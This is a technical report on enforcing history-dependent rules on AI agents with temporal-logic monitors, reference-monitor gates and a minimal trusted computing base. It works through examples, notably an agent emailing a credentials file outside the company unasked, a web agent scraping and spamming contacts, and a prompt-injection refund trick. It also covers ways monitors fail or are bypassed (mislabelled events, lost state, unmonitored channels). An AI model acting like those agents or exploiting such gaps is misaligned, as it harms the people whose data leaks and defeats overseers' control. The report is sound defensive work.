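# Temporal-logic monitors for AI agents, and how to keep them outside the trusted computing base

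## An agent's actions, rules about history, and what has to be trusted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on files, accounts, networks or other systems. The tools are ordinary functions, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. A control program called the harness runs the agent in a loop. As *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the harness gives the model the user's task and the history of earlier tool calls with their results, and the model either outputs the next call or decides that the task is complete.

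Because the model picks its calls as it goes, nobody can list them beforehand, and some of them will be bad. An attacker can take over the agent's choices by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads (prompt injection). Agents also misbehave without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues mention a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message, then scraped the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

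Designers therefore place a trusted component, called a gate, between the model and its tools. Every action must pass through the gate, which allows or blocks it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system whose gate intercepts each candidate action, checks it against a policy and a record of earlier events, and then either passes it to the tool or blocks it and returns feedback to the agent.

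An attempt is an action the agent has requested. It becomes an effect once the gate releases it and a tool carries it out. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes the two because a refusal prevents the effect, but the attempt still belongs in the audit history. Each recorded step, such as a tool call or a person's approval, is an event, and the trace is the sequence of events so far.

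### Why checking each call alone fails

Take an office assistant with one tool for reading files and another for sending messages. Its operator lets it read confidential files, because staff ask for summaries of them. The operator also lets it write to people outside the company, because it answers customers. A gate that examines every call by itself will pass a confidential read and then an external message, and the message can carry the file's contents out of the company. The operator wants a person to look first:

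> After a confidential read, no external send unless a person has approved since the latest such read.

This rule is the report's running example. We can state it exactly in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and its verdicts are easy to work out by hand.

| Relevant events so far | External send now |
|---|---|
| none | allowed |
| confidential read | forbidden |
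| confidential read, approval | allowed |
| approval, confidential read | forbidden |
| confidential read, approval, confidential read | forbidden |
| confidential read, approval, external send | allowed |

An approval counts only if it comes after the most recent confidential read. It then covers any number of messages to any recipient until the next one. Other designs are stricter. In *Agenra* (2026), the gate uses up an approval before the tool runs, and in *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) tie the user's approval to one exact request, including the recipient and the attachment.

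Benchmarks contain the same pattern. In a case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user has the agent read a document cleared for partners and then a confidential internal report, then asks for a summary of both for an external partner. Each read looks safe on its own. In a more direct case from *RePolicy* (2026), an agent is asked to help a colleague get access to a staging database. It reads the credentials file and emails the contents to an outside address without asking anyone. Other history rules require an earlier event. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath et al., 2025) blocks a call when the specification requires an authentication call before it and the trace has none.

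*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent twice runs the same shell command, which uploads a report file to an external site. The first time, the report is harmless and the system allows the upload. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory over the report and runs the command again, and the system refuses. Inspecting the command's text could not distinguish the two cases, because the text is identical.

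Tether follows labels on files, so it still allows the upload of an unrelated public file after the sensitive copy. The running rule is coarser because it tracks only the order of a few kinds of event, not where each piece of data went. After a confidential read, it forbids any unapproved external message, even one unrelated to what was read.

The practical benefit of remembering earlier steps is harder to judge. Tiffany and colleagues compared their history-dependent policies with plain lists of permitted tools, assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, their policies ruled out 62 to 85 percent of attacks, about twice as many as the lists did. But their policies also constrain the arguments of calls, which tool lists do not, so the improvement is not all due to history.

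An agent's rules have to be enforced somewhere a customer's text cannot influence, so writing them into the model's instructions is not enough. In *Securing AI agents*, sasylabs describes a customer-service agent whose instructions forbid refunds above $100 without a manager's approval. A customer then writes that he is the system administrator and authorises a $5,000 refund. The model reads the operator's rule and the customer's claim in the same context, and has to apply the rule while reading text designed to persuade it not to.

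### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, since any of them might write a program to attack it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

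Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to full analysis.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. In Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) this amounts to being capable of proof.

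He used GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, to show what the requirements rule out. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory. But most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as the checking mechanism would not help, because it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several teams had broken into it.

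Anderson's reference monitor does the job of the gate, whereas "monitor" on its own will mean the component that evaluates a temporal rule over the trace. Whether that component belongs inside the gate is a separate question. Anderson's matrix doesn't record past actions, so a cell that permits an external send permits it both before and after a confidential read. To enforce the running rule, the gate must take account of the trace or rely on a component that does.

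For agents, "always invoked" is the hard requirement to meet, because an agent that can run a script has many ways to reach the network. *Kairos* (2026) puts the agent in an isolated environment and checks whatever crosses a small, fixed set of channels, so it doesn't matter whether a tool call or a script caused the effect. The design assumes that no other channels exist. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) puts the check at the tool instead, where the executor rejects any request that lacks a signed permit from the gate. In his tests, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got through. Yet he also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, and by his definition a figure below one means that a few actions ran without a valid permit. He attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test harness injected on purpose. That may be right, but the gap is still hard to reconcile with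 a claim that nothing can bypass the gate.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a system is the set of components whose failure could break the stated security guarantee. "Trusted" here means that people depend on the component, whether or not it is trustworthy.

A component can be critical to one stated guarantee and irrelevant to another. Tong and colleagues explain that, in their system, an attacker who steals the key that signs user confirmations defeats the assurance that a person was present, but cannot forge the user's original authorisation. An attacker who takes over the gateway defeats the core guarantees. So the claim that a monitor is outside the trusted computing base can be true or false only with respect to a particular guarantee.

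The size of the trusted computing base matters because the guarantee holds only if every component in it works. Each added component must be verified and gives attackers another target. Published lists of these components vary widely in length. Sistla and colleagues name the operating system kernel, the layer that traces system calls, the file-system overlay, the network proxy, the code that infers what a command did, and the proof checker, compiler and runtime of Lean 4, the language in which they write and verify policies. *Kairos* names three items: the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. But a short list can still describe a large base, since "the host" includes a whole operating system, which Anderson would have thought much too large to verify.

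Formal proof reduces how much has to be trusted but doesn't eliminate the need for trust. *Agenra* has a core with machine-checked proofs, but the design still requires trust in the Python code that passes calls in, the declarations of where data came from, and the people who review requests. The core can establish that an approval exists and hasn't been used yet, but the proofs don't cover whether the reviewer was right to give it.

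### What a temporal monitor would add

A monitor for the running rule depends on a parser, which reads the formula somebody has written for the rule, and a compiler, which turns the formula into something that can run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compiles each formula into a finite automaton, a table of states with a transition for every possible event. A mistake in the parser or the compiler yields a monitor that enforces a different rule, perhaps one in which an approval from last week still counts. Anderson saw this problem with compilers and asked that they be certified or that somebody check their output independently. Checking the output is attractive for temporal rules, because the automaton for a rule like this one has so few states that a person can read it.

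The automaton receives no raw tool calls, only true-or-false facts about each event, such as "this is a confidential read" or "this message goes outside the company". A labeller, which may be ordinary code or a model, produces these facts. If it gets one wrong, the automaton applies its rule correctly to an inaccurate history. Conventional operating systems have had the same problem. *TALISMAN* (Capobianco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed how three Linux security modules build authorisation queries from programs' requests, and verified the integrity of 80 percent of the 351 arguments involved. The rest included a real vulnerability in two of the modules, AppArmor and Tomoyo, which identify files by pathname but do not normalise names as the file system does. A program can ask for "FOO", the module checks its policy for "FOO", and the file system opens "foo". A labeller with a list of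 confidential file names could fail in the same way.

The request can also be an honest description of less than what happens. A tool that saves a draft may, after an update, also sync it to a shared folder outside the company. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states the condition that has to hold, for an action *a* in a system state *S*:

$$\mathrm{Eff}(S,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a)$$

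Here Req(*a*) is the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified as requested, and Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set that the action actually produces. Every effect in Eff(*S*, *a*) must also be in Req(*a*), but the temporal formula cannot guarantee this.

If the labeller is itself a language model, whether it belongs in the trusted computing base is contentious. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, put language models and heuristic classifiers outside the base, but concede that some policies may depend on them, for instance to decide how sensitive a document is. Enforcement is then deterministic given the classifier's output. That is not enough for the running rule, because a classifier that mistakes a salary list for a lunch menu can cause the release of a forbidden message. By the definition above, the classifier is therefore inside the base for that rule, even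 if an architecture places it outside.

The remaining two additions are the stored state and the libraries. The monitor has to remember whether a confidential read has happened and whether an approval followed it. If a crash wipes that memory, or an attacker edits it, the monitor can carry on as if the read had never happened. The libraries that parse text, run automata and carry messages pose a different risk. Ferrando points out that limiting which event fields a monitor receives does not contain malicious Python code in the same process. A bad library loaded into the gate's process could therefore corrupt the gate as well as the temporal verdict.

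### Two kinds of false permit

Whether faults in this machinery can do harm depends on what counts as harm. A false permit is the release of a forbidden action. Either the gate's own policy or the temporal rule can forbid an action. The gate evaluates its policy with its own trusted code, and the monitor evaluates the temporal rule, which is an additional requirement.

Suppose the gate's policy is a fixed list of outside domains the agent may write to. The agent has read nothing confidential, and it tries to write to a domain that is not on the list. The monitor correctly approves the message because it doesn't violate the running rule. A badly designed gate treats this approval as sufficient and sends the message without checking its own list, which is a false permit against the gate's policy.

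Now suppose the agent reads a confidential file, nobody approves anything, and the agent sends a message to a partner whose domain is on the gate's list. The monitor has just restarted and lost its record of the read, so it reports no violation. The gate finds the domain and releases the message. This follows the gate's policy but is a false permit under the temporal rule. Whether engineers can connect an untrusted monitor so that its failure never lets a forbidden action through therefore depends on whether the gate's policy or the temporal rule forbids the action.

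The opposite error is a false refusal, the refusal of an action that every rule allows. For example, the agent reads the confidential file and a person approves the message, but the monitor misses the approval event and reports a violation, so the gate refuses the message. Nothing leaks, but the agent's work stops. Ferrando notes that when the monitor cannot tell a safe history from an unsafe one, refusing avoids the unsafe release at the risk of refusing something safe. A gate that refused everything would have no false permits of either kind. Refusing the unapproved message about lunch after a confidential read is not a false refusal, because the running rule forbids that message, and an operator who dislikes this result has to change the rule.

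## Writing rules about history in linear temporal logic

English rules can be ambiguous, but a monitor needs a rule with only one meaning. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express rules about the order of events in a single run without ambiguity. Its smallest formulas are propositions, which are true or false of a single event. The running rule uses three: *read* is true when the event reads a confidential file, *send* when it sends a message to someone outside the company, and *approve* when it is a person's approval. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if ... then") combine propositions. Temporal operators relate an event to the events before or after it.

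### Operators for the future and the past

The events of a trace are numbered from 0. Every formula is true or false at each event, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at event 0.

| Operator | True at event *i* when | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | event *i*+1 exists and φ holds there | X *log*: the next event writes to the log |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at *i* and at every later event | G ¬*wipe*: the agent never wipes a disk |
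| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at *i* or at some later event | F *booked*: the agent books the trip at some point |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at *i* or later, and φ holds at every event before that, starting from *i* | ¬*pay* U *quote*: a quote arrives, and the agent pays nothing before it |
| Y φ (previously) | event *i*−1 exists and φ holds there | Y *preview*: the event just before was a preview |
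| O φ (once) | φ holds at *i* or at some earlier event | O *login*: the agent has logged in |
| H φ (historically) | φ holds at *i* and at every earlier event | H ¬*read*: the agent has read nothing confidential so far |
| φ S ψ (since) | ψ holds at *i* or earlier, and φ holds at every event after that, up to and including *i* | ¬*logout* S *login*: the agent logged in and has not logged out |

Security rules rely heavily on "until" and "since", and their exact definitions settle the borderline cases. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define "until" for a finite trace π whose final event has the number *last*:

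$$\pi,i \models \varphi\ \mathrm{U}\ \psi \iff \exists j\,\big(i \le j \le \mathit{last},\ \ \pi,j \models \psi,\ \ \forall k\,(i \le k < j \Rightarrow \pi,k \models \varphi)\big)$$

The left-hand side reads "φ U ψ is true at event *i* of π". The definition of "since" is its mirror image:

$$\pi,i \models \varphi\ \mathrm{S}\ \psi \iff \exists j\,\big(0 \le j \le i,\ \ \pi,j \models \psi,\ \ \forall k\,(j < k \le i \Rightarrow \pi,k \models \varphi)\big)$$

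In both definitions φ need not hold at event *j* itself, where ψ holds.

"Next" and "previously" depend on what the system records as an event. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) monitors a demonstration in which a weather agent hands greetings to a second agent. After the handover, the next tool call must be the greeting and the one after it must hand control back, which in LTL is G(*toGreeter* → X(*greet* ∧ X *toWeather*)). The monitor advances one step per tool call, so if an engineer changed the logger to record the model's text output as events too, the same correct run would violate the formula. Formulas built from "once" and "since" tolerate irrelevant extra events.

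### The running rule as a formula

In LTL the running rule becomes

$$\mathrm{G}\big(\mathit{send} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{read}\ \mathrm{WS}\ \mathit{approve})\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad \varphi\ \mathrm{WS}\ \psi \;=\; \mathrm{H}\varphi \,\lor\, (\varphi\ \mathrm{S}\ \psi)$$

WS stands for "weak since". Read aloud, the parts are:

- G: at every event in the trace,
- *send* →: if the event is an external message, then
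- H ¬*read*: either the agent has read nothing confidential so far,
- ∨ (¬*read* S *approve*): or a person approved at some point and the agent has read nothing confidential after that.

Take the trace *read*, *approve*, *read*, *send*, numbered 0 to 3. The message at event 3 triggers the rule. H ¬*read* is false because of the reads at events 0 and 2. The only approval is at event 1, so "since" requires that neither event 2 nor event 3 be a read, but event 2 is a read. The formula is therefore false, and the gate should refuse the message. The formula would be true without the read at event 2.

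The weak form of "since" matters when the agent has read nothing. Plain "since" requires a past approval, so an agent that had only looked up opening hours could not answer a customer until somebody approved.

The definition also covers events with two labels. Suppose one tool call reads a confidential file and emails it, so that *read* and *send* both hold at that event. An earlier approval doesn't cover the call, because ¬*read* must hold at the current event too. An event labelled both *approve* and *send* is more dangerous, because it satisfies "since" immediately. If a labeller wrongly labels the agent's own message *approve* because it contains the words "approved by Dana", the message satisfies the rule even if nobody approved it.

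There is an equivalent formula that looks forward from the read:

$$\mathrm{G}\big(\mathit{read} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{send}\ \mathrm{W}\ \mathit{approve})\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad \varphi\ \mathrm{W}\ \psi \;=\; \mathrm{G}\varphi \,\lor\, (\varphi\ \mathrm{U}\ \psi)$$

W is the "weak until" operator, so the agent sends nothing until an approval comes, and never sends anything if none comes. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this operator for a travel-booking agent that must check the distance between two cities before it books a train or a flight.

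The past form suits a gate better because the gate can decide whether the agent may send now from events already on record. According to *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020), restricting a formula to past operators loses no expressive power on finite traces and gives an exponential improvement in computing the automaton. But translating between the two styles takes a lot of computation, so an engineer has to write the rule with past operators from the start to get that benefit.

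### Five common kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Required order | Validate a file before handing it off | G(*handoff* → O *valid*) |
| Freshness | One of the last *k* events before a send is an approval | G(*send* → (Y *approve* ∨ YY *approve* ∨ ... ∨ Yᵏ *approve*)) |
| Revocation | A grant allows sends until someone revokes it | G(*send* → (¬*revoke* S *grant*)) |
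| Single-use approval | Each approval covers one send | G(*send* → Y(¬*send* S *approve*)) |
| Separation of duties | Someone other than the requester approves each payment *p* | G(*pay*(*p*) → ∃*x* (O *approve*(*x*,*p*) ∧ ¬O *request*(*x*,*p*))) |

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the required-order formula and applies it to the output files of a video-processing agent. The revocation rule uses plain "since" because an agent with no grant on record has no permission to send.

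In the single-use formula, the Y moves the test back one event so that the message being checked doesn't count as having already used the approval. Unused approvals don't accumulate. After *approve*, *approve*, *send*, another *send* is a violation because a send has happened since the latest approval. To add single use to the running rule, an operator can also enforce G((*send* ∧ O *read*) → Y(¬*send* S *approve*)). The running rule allows a second message after a read and one approval, but the added formula makes it a violation.

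Plain LTL can express the first four rules, the freshness rule for any fixed *k*. Closely related rules need more.

**Counting.** An operator might want to let approvals accumulate, with the number of sends never exceeding the number of approvals. That requires a counter with no upper limit, which neither LTL nor any finite automaton has. LTL also can't track whether a count is odd or even. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that no finite-trace LTL formula expresses "the trace has even length", although a regular expression does. Similarly, if a tool's only call, *toggle*, switches an outbound filter on and off, LTL can't express the rule that the agent may send only after an even number of toggles. Xiao and colleagues keep the counters in ordinary code, which supplies the formula with a true-or-false fact such as "at most three refunds so far". That code then has to be as reliable as the formula.

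**Clock time.** The freshness rule counts events, so a few harmless lookups can make a recent approval expire. An approval from last week stays fresh if the agent has done nothing since. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators. G(*send* → O$_{\le 10\,\mathrm{min}}$ *approve*) requires an approval within the ten minutes before each send, so the trace must include timestamps.

**Data values.** Separation of duties compares people and payments, so the formula in the table uses variables and the quantifier ∃ ("there is"), which first-order temporal logic adds to LTL. An engineer could write out every combination of two managers and one payment in plain LTL, but couldn't list next year's payments in advance. Li and colleagues have a similar rule for intermediate files. If file *x* requires validation, the agent must validate *x* before using it. Without the variable, validating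 any one file would permit the use of every other. In the travel example of Anand and colleagues, a distance result below 500 km prohibits flights on that route. Without the cities in the formula, one such result would ban every flight, and one distance check would satisfy the requirement for all routes. Anand and colleagues track each pair of cities separately and pass limits on arguments, such as the booking class, to a constraint solver.

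Metric first-order temporal logic combines time limits with variables. Richer languages require the monitor to store more, as the section on computing verdicts discusses.

### What a gate can enforce by refusing

A safety property is one whose every violation is complete and visible after finitely many steps. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, uses an exact version. A property Γ, understood as a set of permitted runs, is a safety property if for every run σ

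$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Here σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ, and τ is any continuation. Every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed run. The rule in the running example is a safety property, because nothing the agent does later can undo an unapproved send. Any formula that consists of G followed only by past operators is also a safety property, because each violation occurs at a specific event and depends only on the run up to that point.

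Liveness properties require something good to happen, and any finite trace can be continued to satisfy them. F *booked* is an example, because the agent could still book the trip however long it has delayed.

Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Three restrictions follow from that design:

- The mechanism sees only one run, so its verdict can't depend on what the program would have done in another.
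- It can't see the future. If a partial run breaks the policy, it must reject that run even if a later step would repair the breach, because the program might halt before taking that step.
- Whatever it rejects, it rejects after finitely many steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties.

Information flow fails the first condition, because whether a message reveals a salary depends on whether the agent would have written something different had the salary been different, and one run can't show that. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy, which guarantees that none occurs.

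A gate usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue, instead of terminating the program. Schneider considered this too, and found that letting a monitor notify the program instead of stopping it would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. According to Basin and colleagues (2012), Ligatti and others modelled stronger monitors, which can also insert their own actions and suppress the program's.

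No finite trace can violate the rule "every request is eventually answered", or G(*request* → F *answer*), so a monitor enforcing it would never refuse anything. If a customer's request came in a thousand events ago and the agent hasn't answered, the next event could still be the answer, and the same is true after a million events.

A deadline changes this. "The agent answers each request within five events" is a safety property, because the fifth event without an answer violates it. A gate that controls every event that counts toward the five can enforce the rule by refusing everything except an answer after four events without one. If the agent then does nothing, no fifth event occurs and the rule holds, even though the request is still unanswered.

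"Within 24 hours" is also a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by refusing actions, since time passes anyway. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor could enforce the rule if the limit were a number of execution steps. So the converse of his result fails, because some safety properties can't be enforced by a monitor that can only stop a run. Counting events instead of seconds doesn't always help. If the trace includes incoming emails, which the gate records but can't refuse, five of them can use up the agent's allowance. The lecture slides *Execution Monitoring* (2023) credit Basin and colleagues with the relevant distinction between events a monitor controls and events it only observes.

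Anand and colleagues handle obligations differently, by making finishing an action, *done*, that the gate blocks while a required booking is missing. This turns the duty to book into a condition on finishing, G(*done* → O *booked*), which is a safety property. The trip can still go unbooked if the agent crashes or loops forever, because it then never requests *done*.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

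LTL originally described infinite runs, but a monitor has only the events so far. There are two common ways to interpret a formula on those events. De Giacomo and Vardi's finite-trace LTL treats the latest event as the end of the run and returns true or false. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) treats the events as the beginning of a longer run. The verdict is true if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

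Suppose a customer's request has arrived, the agent has read a confidential file, and the run is still going.

| Rule | Finite-trace LTL | Three-valued LTL |
|---|---|---|
| F *read* | true | true |
| G ¬*read* | false | false |
| The running rule | true | inconclusive |
| G(*request* → F *answer*) | false | inconclusive |

The finite-trace verdict in the last row is correct if the run stops here, but a gate that refuses any step that leaves the formula false would block steps the agent needs. For example, the formula is still false after the agent looks up the customer's order, so the gate would refuse the lookup, which the agent needs to answer the customer. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing violations that a later event can repair from permanent ones. Their monitor blocks only permanent violations during the run, and counts an unanswered request as a failure when the session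 ends.

For the running rule, the two interpretations agree on when the formula is false, and the gate only has to check for that. It adds the attempted action to the trace and refuses the action if the formula is then false. It can't wait for the three-valued verdict "true", which never comes because the agent could always break the rule later.

An implementation must therefore release actions when the verdict is "inconclusive", which can lead to a bug. A gate programmed to "release unless the verdict is false" also releases actions when the monitor has crashed and returns nothing. The gate has to treat "inconclusive", which is a verdict the monitor has computed, differently from a missing answer.

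Finite traces can also change a formula's meaning. On an infinite run, GF *save* means that the agent saves its audit log infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, such a formula holds exactly when the last event satisfies the inner condition, so an agent that saved only once, at the end, would pass. Under the three-valued interpretation, the same formula is always inconclusive.

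### Formulas that don't match the rule

A monitor applies whatever formula it receives. If the formula is weaker than the intended rule, the monitor will permit some actions the rule forbids (false permits), and if it is stronger, the monitor will refuse some actions the rule allows (false refusals). Building the monitor carefully won't reveal either mistake.

**Misreadings of LTL.** In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students of an applied logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. Participants did worst at turning English sentences into formulas, which is what a policy author has to do. In one class of 57 students, 47 percent of the answers to this task were wrong, as were 28 percent of the researchers'. For turning formulas into English, the error rates were 23 percent for the students and 15 percent for the researchers. The researchers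 gave only 58 answers to the formula-writing task. Participants were not supposed to use a tool to check what their formulas meant, so an engineer with a test suite should do better.

The commonest mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. In reading them, people often confused "until" with its weak form, including nine of the eleven students who explained their reasoning aloud. Similar slips have very different effects on the running rule:

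| Slip | Resulting formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| G left out | *send* → (¬*read* WS *approve*) | Tests only event 0, before which nobody can have read anything, so it forbids nothing unless one call both reads and sends |
| "Since" for "weak since" | G(*send* → (¬*read* S *approve*)) | Refuses messages before anyone has approved, even if the agent has read nothing confidential |
| "Once" for "since" | G(*send* → (H ¬*read* ∨ O *approve*)) | One approval covers all later reads, however old it is |
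| "Until" for "weak until" | G(*read* → (¬*send* U *approve*)) | Demands an approval after every read, even if the agent never sends anything |

You can check a formula by working out the verdicts for some short traces by hand, before looking at the formula, and then comparing them with the verdicts it gives. The six traces that introduced the running rule reveal the first three mistakes. The fourth doesn't show up in them because each ends with an attempted send. Revealing it requires a trace in which the agent reads a confidential file and then finishes without attempting a send, which the rule allows.

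A program can also compare the formula, on every short trace, with a version of the rule that someone else wrote in ordinary code. With four kinds of event (*read*, *approve*, *send* and anything else), there are only 340 traces of one to four events. Greenman and colleagues suggest that asking people for one satisfying and one violating trace, as well as a translation, might have prevented some of the errors they saw.

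**Rules whose trigger never occurs.** An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the labeller recognises only the email tool as *send*, and the agent posts to an outside chat channel instead, *send* is never true. The running rule then holds on every trace, and a dashboard would show perfect compliance. Schneider raises this problem for his own rule against sending after reading a file. The rule captures the intention only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, some of which may be deep inside the system.

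To detect it, the operator can replace the "then" part of the rule with "false" and check the resulting formula against recorded traces. For the running example, this formula is G ¬*send*. If every trace satisfies it, no recorded event has triggered the rule. The operator should then compare the traces with an independent record such as the network log. If the log shows outbound messages, the labels are wrong. The operator can also break the rule deliberately in a test environment, once through each sending tool, to see whether the monitor reports the violation.

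**Translation by a model.** Several systems use language models to translate the rules in company manuals into formulas. In Anand and colleagues' system, one model translates the manual and another writes test traces from it, labelling each as compliant or not. Ordinary code compares the formulas' verdicts with the labels and sends disagreements back to the translator, which may revise the formula or contest the label. A third model resolves any remaining disagreements, and the loop ends when all the verdicts match the labels or after a fixed number of rounds.

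Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence of consistency with the manual but does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement. It is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because both models work from the same text and may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. For example, the rule "External messages after a confidential read need approval" leaves open whether an approval given before the read counts. If both models assume that it does, the formula passes every test even though nobody decided that earlier approvals should count.

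A better check is to have two models translate the ambiguous sentence separately and have a program search for a short trace on which their formulas give different results, such as *approve*, *read*, *send*. The person responsible for the rule then says whether the agent may send that message. They don't need to know LTL to answer, and the trace becomes a permanent test case. Even if the search finds no such trace, the translations may share a mistake, so that person should also label some traces without seeing either formula.

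## Checking possible futures with computation-tree logic

A formula in linear temporal logic describes the events of one run, but some requirements are about what could still happen. Suppose a security agent can disable an employee's account while it investigates an alert. The operator wants restoring the account to remain possible at every point. The agent may never need to restore it, so the requirement concerns runs that may never take place.

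Computation-tree logic (CTL) can express this. It describes a graph of states, in which an arrow from one state to another means that the second may come next, and labels show which propositions are true in each state. A path is an endless walk along the arrows, so a state in which the agent has finished gets an arrow back to itself. Every temporal operator in CTL comes directly after a path quantifier, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, give the grammar:

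$$\varphi ::= \mathsf{true} \mid p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \land \varphi \mid \mathsf{E}\psi \mid \mathsf{A}\psi, \qquad \psi ::= \mathsf{X}\varphi \mid \varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \varphi$$

Here *p* is a proposition. The other operators are abbreviations: EF φ is E[true U φ], AF φ is A[true U φ], and AG φ is ¬EF ¬φ.

| Formula | True in state *s* when | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| AG φ | φ holds in every state on every path from *s* | AG ¬*wipe*: the agent can never wipe a disk |
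| AF φ | every path from *s* reaches a state where φ holds | AF *closed*: the agent closes the ticket, whatever happens |
| EF φ | some path from *s* reaches a state where φ holds | EF *restored*: the agent can still restore the account |
| AX φ | φ holds in every state that can come directly after *s* | AX ¬*isolate*: the next step isn't an isolation |
| A[φ U ψ] | every path from *s* reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds in every state before it | A[¬*isolate* U *confirmed*]: confirmation always comes, and no isolation precedes it |

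The choice of quantifier can greatly change a requirement. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses both AG(*request* → AF *response*) and EF *response* for an agent that answers users. The first formula requires a response to every request on every path. An agent that can answer one user satisfies the second, even if it ignores everyone else.

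Formulas can also be nested. The operator's requirement is AG EF *restored*. EF *restored* means that some path leads to a working account, and AG requires this in every state the agent can reach.

### What runs can and can't settle

In CTL the running rule becomes AG(*send* → *approved*). CTL has no operators for the past, so the label *approved* has to encode the history. It is true whenever the running rule allows an external message. The formula is false if any run in the graph contains an unapproved external message.

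A single run cannot show whether AG EF *restored* holds. For example, suppose two graphs each have the states "works" and "disabled", and *restored* is true whenever the account works.

| Graph | Arrows | AG EF *restored* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | works → disabled, disabled → disabled, disabled → works | true |
| 2 | works → disabled, disabled → disabled | false |

Both graphs can produce a run in which the account works in the first state and is disabled in every later one. In graph 1 the agent could have restored the account at any time but didn't, while in graph 2 it never could. A monitor that is given only the run has to return the same verdict for both graphs, so it either gets one of them wrong or gives no verdict.

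A run in which the agent restores the account doesn't show whether the formula is true either. If we add to graph 1 a state "deleted" that the agent can enter from "disabled" and never leave, the run "works", "disabled", "works" is still possible, but the formula is now false. For any run, we can make the formula true by adding an unused way back from every state, or false by adding an unused trap.

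Several runs together can settle some questions that one run can't. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2025) studies monitors that collect traces from repeated runs of the same system. One example is the rule that an agent able to pay an invoice must not also be able to change the supplier's bank details. A single run that starts with a payment doesn't reveal a violation. If a second run starts with a change of bank details, the two runs together do reveal one, because both actions were possible in the same starting state.

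If each action follows a login, the two runs are weaker evidence that a single state allowed both actions, because the login may have given the agent a different role each time. Achilleos and colleagues therefore accept such alternatives only after actions that always lead to equivalent states. Many tool calls don't meet this condition, since the same call can return different data on different days. Recording the result as part of the event would help.

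Their minimum for the invoice rule is two runs, one for each alternative, but the monitor may need more because it can't steer the agent into the runs it needs. For rules that apply repeatedly during a run, some faulty systems need more runs than others, and we can't tell how many from the formula.

No number of runs can refute the claim that a system is able to do something. Achilleos and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose a monitor sees finitely many runs of a system that can't perform some action, and correctly rejects it. Adding the action as an extra branch gives a new system that can still produce those runs, so the monitor wrongly rejects it too. AG EF *restored* includes a claim of this kind about every reachable state.

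Checking that formula therefore requires a model of what may happen next. The model can come from a plan the agent has written, a workflow graph such as the fixed stages of a help-desk ticket, or a simulator. An agent that chooses each call only after seeing the previous result has no plan to check, unless its designer makes it write one first.

### Labelling the states of a plan

Suppose the security agent submits this plan, in which the account works in states 0 and 3:

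| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | investigation starts | 1 |
| 1 | account disabled | 2 |
| 2 | evidence reviewed | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | account restored, plan finished | 3 |
| 4 | account deleted, plan finished | 4 |

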